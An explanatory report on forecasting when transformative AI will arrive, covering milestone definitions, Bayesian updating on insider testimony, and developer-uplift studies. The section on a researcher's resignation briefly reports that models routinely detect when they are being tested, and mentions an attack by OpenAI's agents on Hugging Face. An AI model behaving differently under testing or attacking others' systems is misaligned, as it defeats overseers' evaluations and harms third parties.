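# Weighing unrepresentative experts and anecdotes when forecasting transformative AI

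## What is forecast, who forecasts it, and how evidence changes a forecast

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Governments, companies and people choosing careers want to know when it will arrive. Nobody can measure that in advance, so most forecasts rely on what researchers, company staff and practised forecasters say they expect, and these expectations conflict. Someone starting a forecast today might find a remark by a laboratory employee that AI will be doing the laboratory's research within two years, a survey of academics with a median answer of 2047, and an expert panel with a median of 2050. All of these people know something about AI, but the employee's date is about two decades earlier than the others.

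Part of that gap exists because forecasters are answering different questions, so it helps to identify which question each one is answering before deciding whom to believe.

### The milestones

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" describes consequences, which can't be dated to a particular day. Forecasters instead ask about narrower proxies, most of which are defined by what machines can do. The AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

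Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more popular term, but it has no settled meaning. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted under human direction, take it to mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a more exact definition. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, LEAP requires the system to outperform an expert in the top 10 per cent on 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, whose last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027". The report doesn't define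 the term, so people will be able to dispute whether the prediction came true.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defines some of its milestones by what a company would choose to do. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an automated coder exists once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), adds two harder milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

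Some of these stand-ins are further from transformative AI than others. An automated coder could run inside one company for months while the economy outside changed little. The choice of stand-in can also move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, as Sarma and colleagues note, the same pool of respondents gave a median of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a difference of 69 years. Rewording a question while keeping its definition can move the answer by another ten to fifteen years. People who talk about their "timelines" without saying more may have in mind a capability, an effect on the physical world, or the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and thezvi lists several other possibilities in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. It is therefore useful to ask the employee who says "two years" which event they mean.

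Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI can still disagree about when it will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, compares two groups that used the definition from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The platform's forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, while a group of superforecasters gave the same chance by about 2047. The superforecasters answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the platform's figure dates from January 2025. This difference in timing explains some of the twenty-year gap, but probably not all of it. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

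### What a median date leaves out

In this report, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined milestone is reached. The median is the date that the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come before as after. The forecaster may give the median year itself a probability of only a few per cent, though readers can easily mistake it for "the year they expect it".

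The survey respondents whose median forecast for HLMI was 2047 also gave a 25 per cent chance of HLMI by the early 2030s, according to 80,000 Hours. A minister who hears only "2047" will think there are decades to prepare, although the same answers implied a one-in-four chance of having about ten years.

Metaculus publishes the middle half of its forecast distribution along with the median, and the width of that range can change even when the median barely moves. In February 2025, the community forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) had a median of April 2030, with a quarter of the probability before October 2026 and a quarter after April 2038. By late October 2026, the median had moved only seven months, to November 2030, but the middle half had shrunk from eleven and a half years to about eight and a half. Comparing only the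 medians would miss that the forecasters had become considerably more certain. The October distribution is also lopsided, with its lower quartile less than three years before the median and its upper quartile about six years after. This is common in forecasts of dates, since only the early side has a limit.

A forecast may also be conditional. Lifland and colleagues forecast what happens if nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. Suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a 60 per cent chance on that condition and a 10 per cent chance if there is a deliberate slowdown, which they think is 30 per cent likely. The unconditional probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45 per cent. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore call the milestone likely or slightly unlikely, depending on whether they assume no slowdown.

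### Who makes the forecasts

Broad surveys invite thousands of people, usually researchers who have recently published AI papers, and report the views of those who reply. Recruited panels such as LEAP repeatedly put new questions to a chosen group. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. They are practised at handling probabilities but often know less about AI than the researchers do. On platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast, and the site combines the entries. 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who answer Metaculus's AI questions are unusually keen on AI.

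Modelling groups, such as the well-known AI Futures Project, extrapolate measured trends and then adjust the results using their judgement. Some newer forecasters are AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised systems now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions, but that it is still unknown how far this skill carries over to other kinds of question. The question of when transformative AI will arrive is very different from an ordinary forecasting question.

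Leaders of AI companies also make forecasts. They see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also have investors to impress. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher, able to advance deep learning and alignment research, by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That date is a target with no probability attached, and a company can sincerely aim for a date it thinks it has a one-in-three chance of meeting. Anthropic has gone further and predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says it should be more precise and judges it unlikely to come true. Individual employees also say what they expect in interviews, in posts or over dinner, usually without defining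 what they are forecasting or giving a probability.

### The spread in late 2026

The table gives one or more figures for most of these kinds of source.

| Who | Milestone | Date or probability | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, as in Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, as in Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition | November 2026 |
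| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | "Weakly general" AI, an easier set of tests | Median September 2027; middle half September 2026 to November 2029 | October 2026 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | "General AI system": four conditions, including robotic manipulation | Median November 2030; middle half March 2028 to October 2036 | October 2026 |
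| OpenAI, as in The Indian Express | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | November 2026 |
| LEAP panel, as in Lee | AGI: 90% of non-physical work | Median 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey, as in Sarma and colleagues | HLMI: every task | Median 2047 | 2023 |

The AI Futures Project's figures have moved fastest. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a superhuman AI researcher, the harder milestone, a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the group. His colleague Eli Lifland has now moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. A system that can replace a company's researchers can presumably replace its programmers too, so the November figures imply an automated coder at about the same time or sooner, and Kokotajlo's April median is out of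 date. thezvi saw the same evidence but did not go as far, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under".

In late October, the forecast for Metaculus's easier milestone still placed a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Either some forecasters believe that an existing system meets the tests and Metaculus has yet to rule on it, or they have not updated their forecasts. The tests are also a weak proxy for what most readers care about. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's definition of a general AI system both too strict, because it requires robotics, and too lax, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

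### How evidence changes a forecast

The prior is the probability a forecaster gives an event before revising it in light of new evidence. For example, if in the summer of 2026 a forecaster gave a 20 per cent chance to a superhuman AI researcher arriving by the end of 2027, their prior would be 20 per cent.

A forecast is easiest to revise when it is expressed as odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 20 per cent chance is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

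The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For example, an employee might post that progress inside the company is dizzying. Perhaps the chance of hearing such a post is 90 per cent if the milestone is about a year off, and still 75 per cent if it is much further away, because people at AI companies often find progress dizzying. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 divided by 0.75, or 1.2. The employee's confidence matters only to the extent that an employee would sound less sure if the milestone were much further away.

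Bayes' rule in odds form joins these together:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For the post, 1/4 × 1.2 gives odds of 0.3, which is a probability of 23 per cent. The forecaster moves by three points.

The evidence behind the November revision came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which had looked inside Anthropic and estimated how much faster the company was now advancing. Lifland and colleagues read the estimate as implying that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, a speedup of that size by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a speedup had a 12 per cent chance if the milestone was coming by the end of 2027 and a 2 per cent chance if it was not. With a prior of 20 per cent, the overall chance of the speedup is 4 per cent (0.2 × 12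 + 0.8 × 2), about as unlikely as the group reports. The likelihood ratio is 6, so prior odds of 1/4 become 6/4, and the probability of the milestone by the end of 2027 rises from 20 to 60 per cent.

The observation was improbable under both hypotheses, but it still tripled the forecast because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. The example treats the speedup as known, but METR would not have been surprised by a true overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and a forecaster who doubts the estimate should use a ratio nearer to 1. Ratios from several reports multiply in the same way, provided each report adds information that the others lack. If three employees have all seen the same internal chart, their reports should count as little more than one.

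### Calibration and the Brier score

We can check whether a forecaster's probabilities deserve trust once enough questions have resolved. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, of ten events given a 70 per cent probability each, about seven should occur.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being very informative. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that AI will pass each of ten tests by the end of the year, and it passes three. The first gives 30 per cent for every test, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate which tests AI will pass. The second gives 80 per cent for the three that AI passes and 10 per cent for the other seven. These forecasts are slightly underconfident but far more useful.

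The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over the questions. A lower score is better. The forecaster who said 30 per cent throughout scores (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10, which is 0.21. The one who told the questions apart scores (3 × 0.04 + 7 × 0.01) / 10, or about 0.02. Answering 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25.

Almost no forecasts of the date of transformative AI can be scored yet. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and each passing year adds little evidence. If one forecaster gave a milestone a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of a year, another gave it 30 per cent, and it did not arrive, their Brier scores on that question would be 0.01 and 0.09. The likelihood ratio would favour the more cautious forecaster by 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3, so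 it would take several such years to show much about which forecaster is better. People therefore rely on shorter-term questions about AI, where forecasts have been scored, and hope that skill at those carries over.

### Representative and informative sources

A sample is representative when its members resemble the population being surveyed. A representative survey of AI researchers can measure their beliefs accurately even if those beliefs are wrong. A forecaster wants to know what will happen, and when some people know more about that than others, the most representative sample may not be the most useful one.

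Suppose that of a thousand AI researchers, twenty have worked with the unreleased models at the leading companies. A random sample of a hundred would include about two of them, so its median would mostly reflect the views of the other ninety-eight. If the answer depends on how good those models are, the twenty are the people to ask, even though they are unrepresentative. Something similar happened in 2026. The Indian Express reported that the systems behind the acceleration METR found at Anthropic were unreleased internal models, so even a careful, well-read outside researcher answering a survey that autumn could have been unaware of them.

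METR's study is a very poor sample of the AI industry. It covers one company, which had invited the reviewers in. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Lifland and colleagues nonetheless call the study the single biggest influence on their revision. The opposing case also relies on evidence from inside particular companies rather than on a survey. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real work is messier, and the tasks AI can complete much shorter, than the influential forecasts assume.

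There are also good reasons to prefer broad samples. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to apply to work at AI companies, where they hold shares, work together and hear the same arguments, so twenty insiders can all make the same error. Inside knowledge is also less useful for longer-range forecasts. Having used next year's model helps a lot in forecasting next year, but rather little in forecasting whether the economy will look different in 2040. Published researchers are less selected for enthusiasm, although 80,000 Hours points out that expertise in one class of algorithm does not make someone good at judging trends across the field.

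A source with a known bias can still be useful if the forecaster can correct for it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Reading a leader's "in six months" as "in six to eighteen months" would have worked fairly well. Eighteen months is a short record, and the same adjustment could be wrong for the next eighteen. But it is the right kind of adjustment because it is based on how the leaders' past forecasts compared with events, and it does not require the leaders to be representative of anyone else.

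## Weighing one report from a well-placed source

A well-placed source can observe relevant facts that outsiders cannot. Suppose an engineer at a leading AI company tells a friend that a new internal model took an afternoon to finish a job that takes her team a month. She also predicts that AI will be doing the company's research within two years. The friend keeps a forecast for that milestone and wants to know how much to change it.

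### A procedure in five steps

The friend should first separate what the engineer saw from the date she infers. She saw one model do one job. Her estimate of two years draws on that, on other things she has seen at work, and on her theory of how AI progresses, which she may never have tested. He can use the observation in his own forecast, so he should ask what the job was, how many attempts the model needed, and how much of the result her team had to redo. The date is an opinion about the future, and most engineers have no forecasting record he could use to judge such opinions.

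The second step is to ask whether the observation is private, because evidence shouldn't change a forecast that already includes it. If the friend based his prior on a public chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, and the new model falls on the trend line, her story adds little, however vivid it is. The advantage of private knowledge is also temporary, since staff may use a model a few months before customers do, but anyone can test it once it is on sale.

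Third, he should ask how likely she would be to say the same thing if the milestone were far off. Even an honest person may say it either way. Engineers who find AI exciting tend to join AI companies, and a company that is hiring wants candidates to think the great events will happen there. Fundraising adds a motive for anyone who owns shares, because investors pay more for a company they think is close to something enormous. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft registration for a public share offering.

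Someone who fears a catastrophe and puts its chance at 10 per cent within a few years has good reason to raise the alarm now, even though they think it will probably not happen. The alarm therefore doesn't show that they think the milestone is probably near. A report is more informative when the speaker has changed their mind. A sceptic who starts saying "two years" has probably seen new evidence, whereas an enthusiast who has been saying it for the past five would have said it again regardless.

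The fourth step is to ask how the report reached him. If he arranged the dinner before he knew what she thought, her remark is close to a random draw from the views of the company's staff. If he read it in a post that a million people had shared, he is seeing it because it was striking. Retelling may also have turned a "could" into a "will", so he should find the original wording.

He should estimate the likelihood ratio only after that. Its two probabilities will be guesses, but writing them down still helps, because few people would assign 0.9 and 0.1 to a remark that AI company staff make every week.

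### The loudest of two hundred employees

The fourth step can matter more than the others, as an invented example shows. A forecaster gives a milestone a 20 per cent chance of being near. An employee chosen at random would make a certain striking claim with probability 0.02 if the milestone is near and 0.005 if it is not. The forecaster asks one randomly chosen employee and hears the claim. The likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.005, or 4, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1 and the forecast rises to 50 per cent.

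Now suppose the company has 200 employees who make up their minds independently, and the forecaster asks nobody. He simply hears the claim, because whoever makes it gets noticed. What he has learned is that at least one of the 200 made it. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^200 if the milestone is near and 0.995^200 if it is not, so the ratio is

(1 − 0.98^200) / (1 − 0.995^200) = 0.982 / 0.633 ≈ 1.55

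and the forecast rises only to 28 per cent. The employee, the words and the employee's sincerity can be identical in both cases. With 200 people who might speak, somebody probably will even if the milestone is far off.

The forecaster can do better if he knows how many employees spoke. Each claim multiplies the odds by 4. Each employee who could have made the claim but didn't multiplies them by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985. One such employee barely changes the odds, but 199 together multiply them by about 0.05.

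| Employees who make the claim, of 200 | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, from a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 1% |
| One | 0.19 | 5% |
| Two | 0.79 | 17% |
| Three | 3.2 | 45% |
| Four | 13 | 77% |

A single claim now counts against the milestone being near, because about four employees should have spoken up if it were near and about one if it were far off. This holds only if the forecaster would have heard all of them. If contracts or caution keep nine in ten of the would-be speakers quiet, whether or not the milestone is near, the others' silence is weak evidence. One claim then has a likelihood ratio of about 3, and the forecast rises to 43 per cent. The same remark can justify any forecast from 5 to 43 per cent, depending on what the other 199 employees were free to say.

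### Filtered evidence and silence

Evidence is filtered when someone has selected it because it supports, or opposes, a conclusion. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagined a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but can leave facts out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the buyer considers only the facts he mentions, she seems forced to raise her probability that the box holds a diamond with each one, and he can talk her into anything he likes. She can avoid this by also considering what he could have told her but didn't.

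An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a box can carry six different marks, each found on 60 per cent of boxes with diamonds and 30 per cent of empty ones, independently of the others. The arguer truthfully mentions two marks. If the buyer had picked those two herself and asked about them, each would have a likelihood ratio of 2, and together they would move her from even odds to 80 per cent. But if the arguer would have mentioned every mark on the box, the other four must be missing. Each missing mark has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, so the combined ratio for all six is 0.43, and she should move from even odds down to 30 per cent.

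Economists had reached a similar result about sellers. In one model in *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product. The salesman with the best product proves how good it is. Buyers then know that a silent salesman doesn't have the best product, so the one with the second-best gains by proving its quality too, and so on, until only those with the worst stay silent. The argument requires that buyers know the salesman has the information, that he can prove it, and that proving it costs him little.

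Individual employees rarely meet those conditions. An outsider can't tell which of them have used the newest model, and employees may lose their jobs for speaking. Having more potential speakers doesn't necessarily help. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure harms the speaker, adding informed people can leave a listener worse off. Each informed person expects the others' disclosures to move the listener toward their own view, so each has less reason to speak. An employee who thinks progress has stalled also has a reason to keep quiet, since saying so could lower the value of their shares. The absence of leaks about stalled progress is therefore weak evidence that progress is fast.

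Milgrom's argument applies better to companies. Everyone knows that an AI company has tested its own models, and the company can let outsiders check the results. If a company that is raising money hints at a breakthrough but lets nobody examine it, a reader should suspect that the breakthrough is smaller than the company implies. The suspicion should be only mild, because a company may also hide a real advance from its rivals or from people who would misuse it.

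### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic published its recommendations to the White House's science and technology office for a national AI plan. It wrote that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that this was still roughly the company's view. Ryan Greenblatt examined the prediction for Redwood Research that autumn and gave it about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

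Greenblatt first had to work out what Anthropic had predicted. The company's post about its recommendations said "we expect" and cited an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the essay said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The submission itself said that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Someone who read the post would think the company gave the date a better than even chance, while someone who read the submission might guess 25 per cent. Greenblatt used 50 per cent as a working assumption. He thought many people at Anthropic expected only somewhat longer timelines, but he knew of only two, Amodei and Clark, whose timelines were that short. The date is therefore the testimony of two people rather than of a thousand well-informed employees.

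The first three steps of the procedure reduce its weight further. In March 2025 Amodei could see models that were perhaps months from release and the plans for their successors. Nobody could see early 2027, so the date was an extrapolation, which outsiders could also make. Anthropic's leaders had long believed in fast progress, and the company was advising a government, which is more likely to act on a near date than a distant one. Suppose they would have published such a date with probability 0.9 if powerful AI was coming by mid-2027 and 0.6 if it wasn't. These rough guesses give a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise a forecaster's probability from 10 per cent to 14.

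Greenblatt then made the prediction testable. On his reading, powerful AI would be able to do essentially all AI research without human help, nearly all the remote work of most scientific companies and laboratories, and the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Anthropic had published no checkpoints for 2026, so he sketched a path to powerful AI in March 2027. On that path, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September, and would fully automate their work by December. He himself expected about 1.75 times by the end of that year.

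His main argument was that the path ran far above existing trends. METR measures the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, and its measurements pointed to about 16 hours by the end of 2026. Those tasks were tidier than most real work, and completing them is a long way from replacing a company's engineers. He also expected the last few skills needed for full automation to take longer than they appeared to from a distance. Even if progress had matched the fast path through June 2026, he would have raised his estimate only from 6 to 15 per cent, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.8.

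By late November 2026 the predicted window had opened, and Greenblatt's test date was still seven months away. Anthropic had filed its prospectus in October, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* described powerful AI as still "on the horizon". The filing defined powerful AI as AI that can exceed top human experts in nearly all cognitive domains. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that AI could not yet carry out recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors. A company selling shares would have gained a great deal by proving that it already had powerful AI, so by Milgrom's reasoning the lack of any such proof is fairly good evidence that it didn't.

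Yet Greenblatt's slower path looks doubtful too. He estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70 per cent. In November, Lifland and colleagues read METR's study of Anthropic as implying a 1.7-fold speedup, the same 70 per cent. If both numbers are right, the company was much closer to the fast path than to the one Greenblatt thought likely. The comparison is shaky because his conversion was a guess, METR's range was wide, and AI may have been helping with more than engineering. Still, it is a reason not to dismiss Anthropic's prediction as mere salesmanship. The prediction will probably not come true by its stated date, but it may miss by much less than a 6 per cent estimate would suggest.

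Even if Anthropic's forecast clearly fails in July 2027, people should change their views only modestly. Greenblatt assumes that Anthropic meant a probability of 50 per cent, and his own forecast is 6 per cent. On those figures, a miss would favour his forecast by 0.94 to 0.50, a ratio of 1.9, while a hit would favour Anthropic's by 0.50 to 0.06, a ratio of more than 8. As Greenblatt points out, a well-calibrated forecaster who says 50 per cent is wrong half the time.

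### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon had worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so few people were better placed to see what the next models could do.

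Coxon's departure from Anthropic is hard to explain as marketing, though sceptics have long suspected AI companies of advertising the dangers of their products to make them seem all-powerful. People don't usually give up the kind of money he did for a marketing campaign. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. The company went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) noted that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires.

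His sacrifice was incomplete because he kept his OpenAI shares, which would gain value if investors believed that superhuman AI was near. At Stanford in November he called them "blood money" but was reluctant to part with them. He promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations after people mocked him online, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The promise is weaker evidence of his sincerity than his resignation, since he made it under public pressure.

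Even if Coxon is certainly sincere, there is a limit to how far his fear should move a forecast. In an example with invented numbers, a sincere researcher in his position would voice this fear with probability 0.9 if the milestone is near and 0.6 if it is not, a ratio of 1.5. An insincere one would voice it with probability 0.9 either way. A forecaster who thinks sincerity and insincerity equally likely should use a ratio of 0.9/0.75, or 1.2, which raises a prior of 20 per cent to 23. A forecaster convinced by Coxon's sacrifice that he is sincere can use the full 1.5, which raises the same prior to 27 per cent. No further sacrifice could raise it beyond that, because the limit is now how well a sincere researcher's fears track the date, and people have given up much more than shares for beliefs that turned out to be false.

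Coxon also witnessed less than many readers inferred from his posts. He told Mills that models now routinely detect when people are testing them, and that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. Much of his first-hand evidence is about his colleagues. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he heard the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" inside Anthropic, and he said the consensus there was that the next year or two would be decisive. His own claim that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027 is an inference, which assumes that AI systems will soon compress decades of AI research into months.

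Some of this was already public. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had been in the news since July. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that AI had progressed faster in mathematics than Coxon expected, but mathematicians outside the companies could follow that progress too. The new part was his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear to their colleagues in private. If he is right, readers who automatically discount insiders' public statements as hype may be correcting in the wrong direction.

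Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly backed Coxon, writing that staff do believe AI could kill everyone and putting the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. This confirms Coxon's report about beliefs, but it does little to settle when transformative AI will arrive. AI that can kill everyone would have to be extremely capable, so Hubinger must think there is at least a 10 per cent chance of such AI within ten years, but someone whose median date for transformative AI is 2050 could easily agree. Hubinger also still works at Anthropic, so an employee's decision to stay isn't evidence that they think Coxon is wrong.

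*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported support from outside the company. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote an influential paper with Amodei in 2016, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The "now" suggests that he has changed his mind, which makes his statement more informative than a warning from someone who has always said the same thing. However, "meaningful risk" is vague and could mean 5 per cent or 40 per cent.

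The fourth step lowers the ratio again. A hundred million people heard Coxon, out of everyone who worked at the leading AI companies that year, because his words were alarming. Some details changed as the story spread. Fortune's headline attributed his alarm to what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab", but he had spent only four months at Anthropic. Mint reports that he had also talked to Daniel Kokotajlo before he left, and that Kokotajlo told him quitting was the right decision. Kokotajlo's short timelines are widely known, so a forecaster who has already used them shouldn't count Coxon's date as fully separate evidence. A ratio of about 1.2 seems reasonable for someone who had followed the news closely, but it should be higher for someone who had assumed that AI companies talk about danger only to sell their products.

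### How far to defer to insiders

People who trust insiders can point to the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, which came from internal models that outsiders could not try. Insiders also learn things that are hard to benchmark, such as how often they now hand over a task without checking the result. In 2025, Greenblatt gave some weight to a similar argument, that AI had gone from barely doing software engineering on its own to doing it decently in eighteen months, and might need only about another eighteen to automate it. He still relied mostly on his trend lines, and the November evidence suggests that he should have given the argument more weight. Todd found that company leaders' short-range forecasts have also held up fairly well.

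Their incentives can also lead them to understate the risk. After a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it downplays the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. The prospectus also makes recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan. Anthropic therefore had reasons to play up its technology's power to investors and to play down the risk, and a forecaster can't correct for both by applying a single discount.

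One argument against deferring to insiders is that inside knowledge helps less the further off the date is. Nobody at a company has yet seen whether the last 5 per cent of an engineer's job will take AI six months to learn or six years. Insiders also disagree, so deferring to them doesn't settle which date to believe. In 2025 Anthropic's official prediction was earlier than nearly everyone Greenblatt knew of at the company expected. Few insiders commit to checkpoints that would show early on whether they were wrong, so outsiders learn slowly whose judgement to trust.

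The first case is stronger for observations, and the second for dates. A private, specific observation that others could later check can justify a likelihood ratio of 3 or more, while a bare date from the same person rarely justifies more than 1.5. If nothing public matches the engineer's account at dinner of a month's work done in an afternoon, her friend might use 2 for the observation, since it is one job and she may have picked the most impressive. He might multiply that by 1.1 for her date, because she has seen more than she described. Starting from 20 per cent, that takes him to about 35 per cent.

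## Checking reported speedups against measurements

In late 2026, the anecdote that most affects forecasts is insiders' claim that AI makes their company's research several times faster. Forecasters call the factor by which AI tools speed up a defined kind of work "uplift", so a person with an uplift of 3 does in one day what used to take three. Researchers can already measure uplift by timing work, so forecasters can check insiders' reports against the results.

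### What developers felt and what the clock showed

In 2025, METR, whose study of Anthropic prompted the November revisions, ran the best-known test of reported speedups. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes the set-up. Sixteen developers, each with several years of work on a large open-source project, brought lists of real tasks from those projects, from bug fixes to new features. METR randomly allowed AI for some tasks and forbade it for the rest. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool, and most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

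The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but the jobs took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them 20 per cent. If a job would have taken 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 with it. A developer who thinks AI cut the time by 20 per cent must believe the job would have taken about 149 minutes without it, which is an overestimate of about half.

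The trial is out of date as evidence about AI tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is many generations old, and even at the time one of IBM's engineers called its successors much better. The trial is still useful as evidence about self-reports. Experienced people judged their own work, on tasks they had chosen, and were wrong about whether the tool helped at all. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told IBM that it could not explain why. Quentin Anthony, who took part, compared the model to a button with a 1 per cent chance of solving everything, which is more fun to keep pressing than doing the work. If he is right, people's reports partly reflect how pleasant the work felt, and better models won't change that.

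The trial covered only sixteen people using one generation of tools, which is too little evidence to justify dividing every self-report by 1.5. It casts the most doubt on small claims. Someone who reports an uplift of 1.3 may well be working more slowly than before, but a reported uplift of 5 probably reflects some real gain, at least on the jobs the person has in mind.

### The developers who would not work without AI

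METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. The raw results showed a speedup of 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the newcomers, both with wide margins of error. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger because of which developers chose not to take part.

Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation for redesigning the experiment. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. And some participants now ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could reliably say how long they had spent on any one task.

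An invented example shows how much the refusals could matter. Suppose AI makes 40 of 100 developers three times as fast and the other 60 only 1.1 times as fast. If everyone takes part and does equal work, the group's time falls to 68 per cent of what it was, a speedup of 1.47. If 30 of the 40 developers who gain most refuse, the remaining 70 developers' time falls only to 83 per cent, and the trial measures a speedup of 1.21. The trial could also miss some jobs, because developers had to list theirs in advance and could leave off any they dreaded doing by hand.

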